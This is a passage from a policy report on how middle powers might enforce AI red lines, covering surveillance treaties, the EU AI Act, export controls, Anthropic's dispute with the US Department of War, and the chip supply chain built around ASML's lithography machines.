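| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 17 (1966) | No one may suffer "arbitrary or unlawful interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence" | States may suspend the article in a public emergency | Binds more than 170 states, including the United States and Russia; China signed but never ratified |
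| Convention 108+ on personal data (2018) | Processing must be "proportionate in relation to the legitimate purpose pursued" | National security, if the exception is "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" | Needs 38 ratifications; had just over 30 by 2025 |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Parties must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on some uses | States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security; defence is outside it altogether | One ratification by October 2026; needs five |
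| EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024) | No live face recognition by police in public "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" for listed aims | Systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Binding in the EU; the bans have applied since February 2025 |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" | None | Voluntary |

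Only the UNESCO text prohibits mass surveillance outright, but it is not binding and does not define the term. China and Russia were among the members that accepted it. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has said it will leave again at the end of 2026.

Article 17 of the Covenant has the widest reach, but its force depends on the meaning of "arbitrary". The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, has said since 1988 that even lawful surveillance must be reasonable in the circumstances. In the document setting out that view, it also wrote that surveillance, "whether electronic or otherwise", should be prohibited, but governments have ignored that sentence. The committee's findings do not bind states, and it can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, which the United States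 and Britain have not. Washington also holds that the Covenant does not protect people outside American territory. On that reading, the Covenant does not limit what American agencies intercept abroad.

Convention 108+ would modernise a 1981 data protection treaty with 55 parties, including Mexico, Argentina and Senegal. The old treaty let parties exclude whole categories of data by declaration. The new version removes that option and requires "independent and effective review and supervision" of processing for national security. This modest requirement is important because it brings intelligence agencies under the treaty.

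The Council of Europe, a human rights body of 46 states that is separate from the EU, took the opposite course in its AI convention. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so all three of those are still needed.

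The Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026) draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain the delay. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights as soon as they sign, without doing the domestic work of ratifying. Entry into force would also set up a conference of the parties, which could gradually turn broad principles into specific expectations. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly symbolic.

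Even if every state ratified the treaty, it would do little about mass surveillance. A state could exempt its intelligence services entirely, leaving them bound only by the international law they must already respect. The EU's ratification does not cover its members' intelligence services either, because the EU's own treaties leave national security to each member state.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

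The EU's AI Act contains the most precise prohibitions in force anywhere. Police may use live face recognition in public only to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. The country must first pass a law that allows it, and a court or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The conditions for searching recorded footage are looser, although searching footage of a protest an hour later can reveal almost as much about who attended.

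Article 5 also bans, without exception, "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage" to build recognition databases. This red line is easier to apply than a ban on "mass surveillance" because it forbids a specific act by an identifiable company. Clearview AI, an American firm, built such a database from billions of online photos. It has largely ignored the fines that European privacy regulators imposed on it, which shows that even a clear rule has little effect on a company whose staff and assets are outside Europe. The EU can also restrict an AI model's access to its market, but that power is subject to the same security exclusion as the rest of the Act.

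That exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. But the system must be used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes. If the police use the same system for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. Other EU law fills part of the gap. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may not order telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data unless there is a serious threat to national security, and then only for a limited time. Several governments have since looked for ways to keep as much of the data as they can.

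### Bulk interception in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights gave the clearest ruling on bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* in May 2021. Campaign groups and journalists had challenged the British programmes that Snowden revealed. The judges found unanimously that Britain had violated the right to privacy. But they accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect its security if safeguards apply at every stage.

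The Court treated the intrusion as growing more serious at each step, as an agency captures traffic, searches it, has analysts read the results, and then stores or shares them. It required an independent body to authorise the operation at the outset, and others to supervise it and review it afterwards. Britain fell short because a minister had approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms, and terms linked to a particular person did not need prior approval. By then Britain had replaced the law with one that gives judges a role. Sweden lost a similar case on the same day, on narrower grounds.

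One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, wrote that the Court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". His complaint has some force, since a government can now answer critics by pointing to its procedures. The judgment regulates mass surveillance without banning it, but it does bind Britain, which no declaration against the practice has done, and it gives lawyers specific defects to look for.

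For a coalition, this means European states can't claim that human rights law already forbids bulk interception. A treaty banning it would go well beyond what their own court requires, and seven of them would have to change their practice. The more promising target is how agencies analyze messages after intercepting them. The Court's steps are based on the assumption that intrusion is worst when a person examines somebody's messages. If a model reads everything and draws conclusions about everyone, the serious intrusion happens before any analyst has chosen whom to look at. A rule against profiling people in bulk would fit the Court's reasoning and still let agencies search for known suspects.

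### Controlling the suppliers

Few police forces build their own surveillance systems, so a coalition can also regulate the companies that sell them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added equipment for intercepting mobile phones to its control lists in 2012. In 2013 it added systems for monitoring internet traffic and software for creating and running spyware. The lists are not binding in themselves, and each government decides which export licences to grant. Members add items by consensus, which gives Russia a veto, and China is not a member. The entry on internet monitoring covers only systems that meet all of several technical criteria, and the lists do not cover face recognition as such.

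The EU went further in a dual-use regulation that took effect in September 2021. A government can require an export licence for unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for "internal repression" or serious violations of human rights, and an exporter that knows of such a use must report it. But these rules cover only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", and a visible camera network is not obviously covert. The Commission's 2024 guidance says that face recognition may qualify in some circumstances, so exporters and licensing officials can still disagree about whether the rules cover the most common tool of mass surveillance.

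Refusals have been rare. In 2017 the Dutch news site De Correspondent and its partners collected records from 17 EU governments and counted at least 317 licences for surveillance exports and 14 refusals over the previous few years. Some exporters may have asked officials informally and never applied, so the number of abandoned sales could be higher. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence it had given the spyware firm Hacking Team, and a year later it revoked a licence it had given another company, Area, to sell internet monitoring equipment to Egypt.

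Companies exported much of this technology legally. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold face-recognition software, cameras and behaviour-analysis tools to Chinese police bodies or institutions connected with them. The exporters needed no licence. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed sales of the spyware Predator to Madagascar after the new regulation took effect. Other exporters seem to have evaded the rules. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the German firm FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

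Spyware has received the most diplomatic attention. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024, and in April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code on buying and using commercial hacking tools. They included Hungary and Poland, whose agencies had bought the Israeli spyware Pegasus. Israel, home to several leading vendors, did not join. The code may help journalists and dissidents. Spyware is a serious abuse, but it mostly infects one chosen phone at a time, so it falls outside the definition of mass surveillance. Agreement on spyware is therefore weak evidence that the same governments would give up watching everybody.

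American pressure has influenced Israel more than the code has. After Washington put NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, on a trade blacklist in November 2021, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries to which its firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. To have a similar effect, a coalition of middle powers would have to threaten a comparable loss of business.

Chinese vendors would be harder to reach. In a 2019 survey, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries, 63 of which had technology from Chinese companies. American firms supplied 32 countries and the Japanese company NEC supplied 14. The figures are old, and they include every country with a system, whether or not the government abuses it. They still suggest that a buyer refused by Europe and Japan could find another supplier. Moscow has relied on software from a Russian firm, NtechLab.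 Such vendors need chips, though often not the most advanced ones.

Export controls therefore can't keep cameras from a determined government, but they can stop European and Japanese companies from taking part and raise the cost for governments that prefer their products. The simplest improvement would be to delete the word "covert" from the EU's definition and require an export licence for any system that identifies people across a city. Coalition members buy the same systems, and would then have to justify doing so.

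### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, tried to set its own limits. American agencies began using its model Claude in November 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, started using a version made for national security work. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a court decision of March 2026, records no sign that the department objected to those terms until the autumn of 2025. In talks on a wider deployment, the department then asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

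Anthropic told the court that Claude was not reliable enough for surveillance, because it might retrieve far more than anyone intended and so break the law by accident. The company also publicly called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Better models would remove only the practical objection, so a treaty against surveillance should not rest on claims about what AI can't yet do.

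The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But Anthropic was worried about legal practices, such as buying location records. The two positions are compatible if the two sides meant different things by mass surveillance, a term that "all lawful uses" left the government to define. The department really objected to giving a supplier any say over operations. That is a reasonable concern for an army, since a contractor that could refuse a task in the middle of a battle might get people killed.

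On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened both to exclude the company as a security risk and to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hours later American forces were reportedly using Claude in operations against Iran (Hiebert, 2026, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that, according to the court, the department had never before applied to an American company.

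The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in late March while the case went on. Her final ruling, on 27 August, held that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Anthropic in court, welcomed the decision in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

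The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, in an order published by Reason (2026) that attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the rulings differ. The law at issue in San Francisco concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers a risk from "any person", which the majority held requires no hostile intent. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

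The evidence was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had declined to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law also requires malicious intent.

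Both rulings stand for now. The San Francisco injunction protects Anthropic from the wider measures, but the department can still exclude Claude from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court seems not to have ruled on the request by early December.

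The department had not softened its position by 20 November, when its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, as Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. He complained that the company forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two exceptions in the March court record, so he may have had other terms in mind or been overstating the dispute.

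### What a company's limits can replace

Anthropic's restrictions filled a gap in public law. The EU's AI Act exempts national security, and American law permits agencies to buy personal data. A contract can forbid both uses without a treaty, and it can cover classified work that no foreign inspector will ever see. The refusal also forced the department to explain itself in court. Anthropic survived the refusal and listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have failed before the first hearing.

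But the restriction applied only to Anthropic's own product. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of the ban, and xAI has begun to supply its model Grok. Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher whom Hiebert quotes, warned of a "race to the bottom" if contracts go to whoever crosses ethical lines first. OpenAI said that its agreement also excluded mass domestic surveillance, so the race may not have gone as far as he feared. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud, which its national security chief said would keep them out of weapons. That safeguard does less to prevent surveillance, because an agency can analyse a purchased database in a data centre.

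A company also has trouble checking what a customer does on a classified network. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic can't alter Claude after delivery, so Anthropic probably can't see much of how agencies use it either. Enforcing the limit then depends on the customer's honesty or on a whistleblower.

The limit offers almost nothing to people outside the United States, because it covers only surveillance of Americans. Anthropic says it supports lawful foreign intelligence. A Canadian or a Kenyan whose messages pass through an American cable gets no protection from the limit, whereas human rights treaties are supposed to protect people regardless of nationality. Middle powers therefore can't leave even principled American companies to set this red line for them.

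Middle powers could make it safer for companies at home to refuse unsafe uses. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), from the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, argues that public rules should let companies refuse such uses or attach conditions. It suggests that middle powers lead on agreeing red lines. A parliament could write the ban on bulk profiling into its procurement law, so that every bidder faced the same limit, and forbid ministries from punishing suppliers that insist on it. It could also extend the ban to the profiling of foreigners, which would give other countries in the coalition a reason to do the same.

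## Which countries control advanced chipmaking, and which harms that control can reach

A middle power may host a company that the chip industry cannot do without, even though it has no authority over foreign armies, police forces or AI laboratories. Developers train the most capable AI systems on chips that only a few factories can make, and those factories depend on equipment and materials from the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers could pool such specialities to gain collective bargaining power. How much this would help with red lines depends on how quickly cutting off supplies takes effect and whether the people who cause the harm need advanced chips.

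### From design to data centre

American companies dominate the design of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for the most advanced AI systems, and Google and Amazon design some of their own. These companies use design software that comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and from Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but grew out of an American company.

Nvidia owns no chip factories and sends its designs to contract manufacturers, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the contract manufacturing market at 75%, Samsung's at 6% and that of China's SMIC at 5%. These figures include older, simpler chips, so they understate TSMC's lead in advanced chips and overstate SMIC's position. Taiwan would be an awkward member of any coalition because it is not in the UN, so it cannot join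 most UN treaties, and it relies on American support for its defence.

TSMC buys its most important machines from ASML, a Dutch firm, and many of its chemicals from Japan. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, together dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires (Yadav and Advani, *Beyond ASML*, 2026). Another Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, sells the machines that apply the coating. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make much of the equipment that deposits and etches the layers of a chip.

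An AI processor also needs very fast memory beside it. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this high-bandwidth memory, and the American firm Micron makes nearly all the rest. TSMC usually mounts the memory and the processor in one package. Manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the packages into servers and ship the servers to data centres. American companies own most of the largest data centres.

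### How an EUV machine prints a chip

ASML's most advanced machines print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which does not occur naturally on Earth. ASML and Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describe how the machine makes it.

1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second, 50,000 of them every second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake.
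3. A much stronger pulse turns the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that its tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each. The plasma gives off EUV light.
4. A mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight collects the light, and further mirrors guide it to the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.
5. The light bounces off the mask. More mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist.
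6. Other machines wash away part of the photoresist, etch the pattern into the wafer and strip off what remains of the coating. The factory then starts on the next layer.

TRUMPF, the German company that supplies the laser, explains that EUV machines need a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. The machines use mirrors because glass lenses would absorb the light too. Each mirror must sit within a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) of its intended position, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

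The advantage of EUV follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly k × λ ÷ NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the manufacturing process. The older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres and put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises their NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. A standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the same sum gives about 12 nanometres. (The names of chip generations, such as "5-nanometre", are labels and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

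Factories can print finer features with DUV light by exposing a single layer several times, but each extra exposure adds time and cost and raises the risk of defects.

### Three tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few firms or countries can perform and that others cannot quickly replace. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's study of ASML, sets three tests for one: buyers have few substitutes, newcomers face high barriers, and engineers cannot easily design around it.

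EUV lithography passes all three. ASML makes every EUV machine on the market. Developing the technology cost tens of billions of dollars by some estimates, and the light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. A rival also could not buy the necessary experience, because ASML's engineers learn some repairs only by doing them on machines in customers' factories. Engineers have looked for alternatives to EUV for years. Canon, for example, sells a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them, but the stamps wear out too quickly for the most advanced chips.

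The Netherlands shares control of this chokepoint with the United States and Germany. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build the light source for ASML's machines, and it needs TRUMPF's laser to do so. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Germany or the United States could therefore halt production, just as the Dutch government could, and the US government has used its position in talks over Dutch exports.

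Suppliers at other steps in the chain are easier to replace. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and as Liu recounts, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Korean firms soon replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a gas used for etching and cleaning, but they still buy a great deal of Japanese photoresist. South Korea is strong in memory chips, but American buyers can also turn to Micron, while buyers of EUV machines have no alternative supplier.

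### How far China has come

China is the only country seriously trying to replace the whole chipmaking supply chain, because export controls have left it little choice. It has moved fastest in simpler equipment. The broker Bernstein estimates that domestic suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026 (cited in Hindustan Times, *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, 2026).

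Progress in lithography is slower. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. By one estimate, Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. At five a year, domestic manufacturers would need 68 years to build that many, though their output will presumably grow.

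SMIC uses imported DUV machines to make AI processors for the Chinese company Huawei. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, cite an assessment that the best Chinese phone processor of late 2025 performed like the one in a top phone from three years earlier. Home-built immersion machines will probably give China more chips of the present kind. Kwang and Lee suggest the machines could help Chinese firms make more advanced chips, but that seems doubtful, because they use the same 193-nanometre light as the imported ones, and a Bernstein analyst says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their designs any further with the tools they have.

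Reuters revealed in December 2025 that China also has an EUV prototype. James reported that it had made no chips by August 2026. In October, Jo (2026) was still sceptical of Chinese claims of a breakthrough in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. That month a start-up called Langdao Silex claimed that its EUV light source produced 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* describes its plan for one of 1,000 watts. Langdao appears to have measured its 15 watts at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb much of the light, and it did not switch the device on when it displayed it at a trade fair. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* cites an estimate that the firm needs three to five more years to bring its technology to market. Even then, it would have only the light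 source, which is one part of a working machine.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that China still had "a very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). He was speaking to investors and had reason to play down competition, but the evidence supports him. He added that losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese firms much more motivation to build their own.

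Middle powers have also discussed alternatives. Yadav and Advani propose that Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates jointly develop a rival EUV machine. They give no budget or date, and nothing suggests that the four governments have taken up the idea.

### Why a cut-off takes years to bite

Refusing to deliver a lithography machine prevents a factory from expanding, but it doesn't stop the machines already installed there or remove chips from data centres.

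A hypothetical country has 10 million AI chips in its data centres. Its suppliers made 4 million chips last year and expected to make 30% more each year. A coalition then stops all deliveries of new chipmaking machines, and output stays at 4 million a year.

| | Chips in use, output frozen (millions) | Chips in use, output growing by 30% a year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.0 | 10.0 |
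| After one year | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| After two years | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| After three years | 22.0 | 30.7 |

After three years the country has 28% fewer chips than it would have had without the cut-off, but more than twice as many as when the cut-off began. In practice the effect would come later, because factories take months to install new machines and would still be bringing into use those delivered just before the cut-off. Newer chips are also more powerful, so a country stuck with old designs would fall further behind its rivals than the chip counts in the table show.

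Withholding servicing and spare parts would work faster, because it affects factories that already exist. If output in the example held steady for a year and then halved each year, the country would make 4 million, 2 million and 1 million chips over three years. It would then have 17 million, still more than it started with. The stock would begin to shrink only when chips wore out faster than the factories replaced them.

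Nobody outside the industry knows how quickly China's chip output would fall without ASML's maintenance. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that the share of working chips in Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months, but it doesn't name a source. The machines plainly need a lot of maintenance, since ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). But a lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that if ASML withdrew, a Chinese company would probably hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. A servicing ban might therefore cut China's output for a few years and then help the country become independent.

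The effect of export controls also depends on the country they target. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so withholding those machines would add no new pressure there. Blocking sales of new DUV machines would matter less than it once did because, IO+ reports, the two main Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. The strongest remaining measure against China is therefore refusing to service the machines it already has.

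To put pressure on the United States, a coalition would have to stop deliveries of chipmaking machines to the factories that make American chips, most of which are in Taiwan. This would be powerful because the missing machines would be hard to replace. ASML plans to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, and it expects demand to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028. But Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Their companies would suffer first, and South Korea is one of the countries a coalition would most want as a member.

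### Which harms need advanced chips

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips. In 2024 Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, and companies have since built much bigger clusters. A developer that can't buy chips on this scale will fall behind. Autonomous drones, biological design tools and face recognition need far less computing power.

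On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where on-board software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found no antennas in the wreckage, but they did find cameras and a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars.

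This is the best-documented case so far of an autonomous weapon killing civilians, though the evidence comes largely from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. They say they read the drone's code and saw which kinds of objects it had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed that reporters' photographs showed Jetson Orin modules, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Other Russian weapons also use Jetson Orin modules. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* describes one, the V2U drone, which is built around a $249 version.

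ASML's EUV monopoly does not restrict the supply of chips for these drones, because Samsung makes the Orin chip with older DUV machines. Nvidia does not sell the Orin module in Russia, but resellers elsewhere do, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) took the case as a sign of how hard it is to deny such technology to an adversary. The modules are also easy to smuggle, since a thousand would fit in a few crates. Tighter checks on resellers could raise the price and delay some shipments, but they would not stop an army from getting the one cheap computer it needs for each drone.

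Biological design tools vary more in the computing power they need for training. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips over a few weeks. The genome model Evo 2 took more than 2,000 H100 chips and several months, which is out of reach for most laboratories but well within a government's means. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Using a finished tool takes much less computing power than training it, often a single chip.

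Face recognition needs the least computing power. The researchers who developed ArcFace, a widely used method, trained their models on four graphics chips in the late 2010s. The US standards institute NIST tests such software on ordinary processors. A citywide camera network needs many more machines, but they don't have to be new. Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow's system ran on chips from Nvidia and Intel, which the city could keep using after the two companies stopped selling to Russia.

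Surveillance could require more computing power if an agency used a large language model to read everybody's messages, but even this may take few chips. Suppose 100 million people each send 50 messages a day of 20 words, or 100 billion words a day in all. If one advanced chip can run a small model over 5,000 words a second, about 230 chips could keep up. A larger model might need ten times as many, which is still a small fraction of a frontier training cluster. These assumptions are rough, but they would have to be far off before a shortage of chips stopped a determined government.

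| Activity | Computing it takes | What cutting off new chipmaking machines would do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier general-purpose model | Tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, for months | Slow the next generations, after a delay |
| Getting help with a biological weapon from a chatbot | As above to train the model; an internet connection or a few chips to use it | Delay more capable models, but not affect released ones |
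| Designing proteins or genomes | From about a hundred chips for weeks to a few thousand for months; often one chip to use the tool | Very little |
| Flying a drone that picks its own target | One module costing a few hundred dollars | Almost nothing |
| Recognising faces across a city | A few chips to train the software; ordinary servers to run it | Almost nothing |
| Reading a whole population's messages | Hundreds or thousands of advanced chips | Little, unless the agency wants the largest models |

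Chip controls still matter for biological weapons because a few companies with very large clusters train the general models most likely to help a beginner make one. A coalition could delay more capable models, giving governments time to write testing rules and make DNA suppliers screen orders. That time is limited because better methods reduce the number of chips developers need. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months as methods improve. If that pace held for three years, a developer could then match today's best model with about a twentieth of the chips.

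A coalition might achieve more by attaching conditions to the supply of chips than by cutting it off. Chipmakers want new machines every year, and some have already asked ASML about orders for 2030. Governments that license exports of these machines could require that the resulting chips go only to data centres whose operators test new models for help with biological weapons before releasing them. That would come close to a behavioural red line, and it would apply to companies in countries that had never signed a treaty. To enforce it, the governments would need to track chips after sale and be willing to refuse an export licence when a large American company broke the rule.

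## Whether control of a chokepoint gives a country leverage

A government will refuse an important American supplier a licence for chipmaking machines only if it expects to withstand Washington's response. Dylan, whose study of ASML set out the tests for a chokepoint, defines leverage as the ability to change or limit a leading power's decisions. A country need not state a threat to have leverage, as long as the leading power believes supplies might stop.

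The main test case is the negotiation between the American and Dutch governments from 2022 to 2024 over which of ASML's older chipmaking machines China could buy. The Netherlands should have had more leverage than most middle powers, because few companies are as hard to replace as ASML. If it had little, countries with weaker chokepoints probably have less.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

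American export law covers some goods that contain American parts or were made with American technology, even if the goods have never been in the United States.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product stays outside American law for most destinations if no more than 25% of its value comes from American parts that would need a licence if shipped there on their own. A €60 million machine with €6 million of such parts could therefore go to China without an American licence. Under a zero de minimis rule, the whole machine needs a licence if it contains even one such part.

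During Donald Trump's first term, ASML was due to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine's American content was below the 25% threshold, so at that time Washington still needed a Dutch decision to stop the sale. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan commentary, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. After the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed.

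The foreign direct product rule covers products made with American technology, so it can apply to a machine with no American parts. According to the trade economist Rogowsky, a product must meet two tests. It must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from equipment that is, and it must be going to a listed company or a listed use. In December 2024, the United States adopted a version for chipmaking equipment that covers machines that merely contain a chip made with American tools, as almost every modern chip is.

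A company such as ASML then has to do the following before a sale:

1. Trace the American parts, software and technology in the machine, including those its suppliers used.
2. Find out which factory will use the machine, who owns the factory and what it makes.
3. If either rule applies, ask the US Commerce Department for a licence, even though neither seller nor buyer is American.
4. Wait for an answer, and cancel the sale if the department refuses.

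A company that ships without a licence risks heavy fines, and the department can ban American firms from supplying it. ASML could not build EUV machines for long under such a ban, because the machines' light source comes from San Diego.

Allies can keep control of their own licensing by adopting the same restrictions. The December 2024 rule exempted machines exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls, but not those exported from South Korea or Taiwan.

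### The talks of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and urged its allies to follow. President Biden raised ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an agreement with the Dutch that neither side published. Japan joined the agreement too, according to Rogowsky.

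The rules that followed sort DUV machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns each new pattern with the one beneath it. A lower figure means more precise alignment. Dylan sets out the sequence.

| Date | Government | Overlay covered | ASML models | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | 1.50 nanometres or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | ASML needed a Dutch licence |
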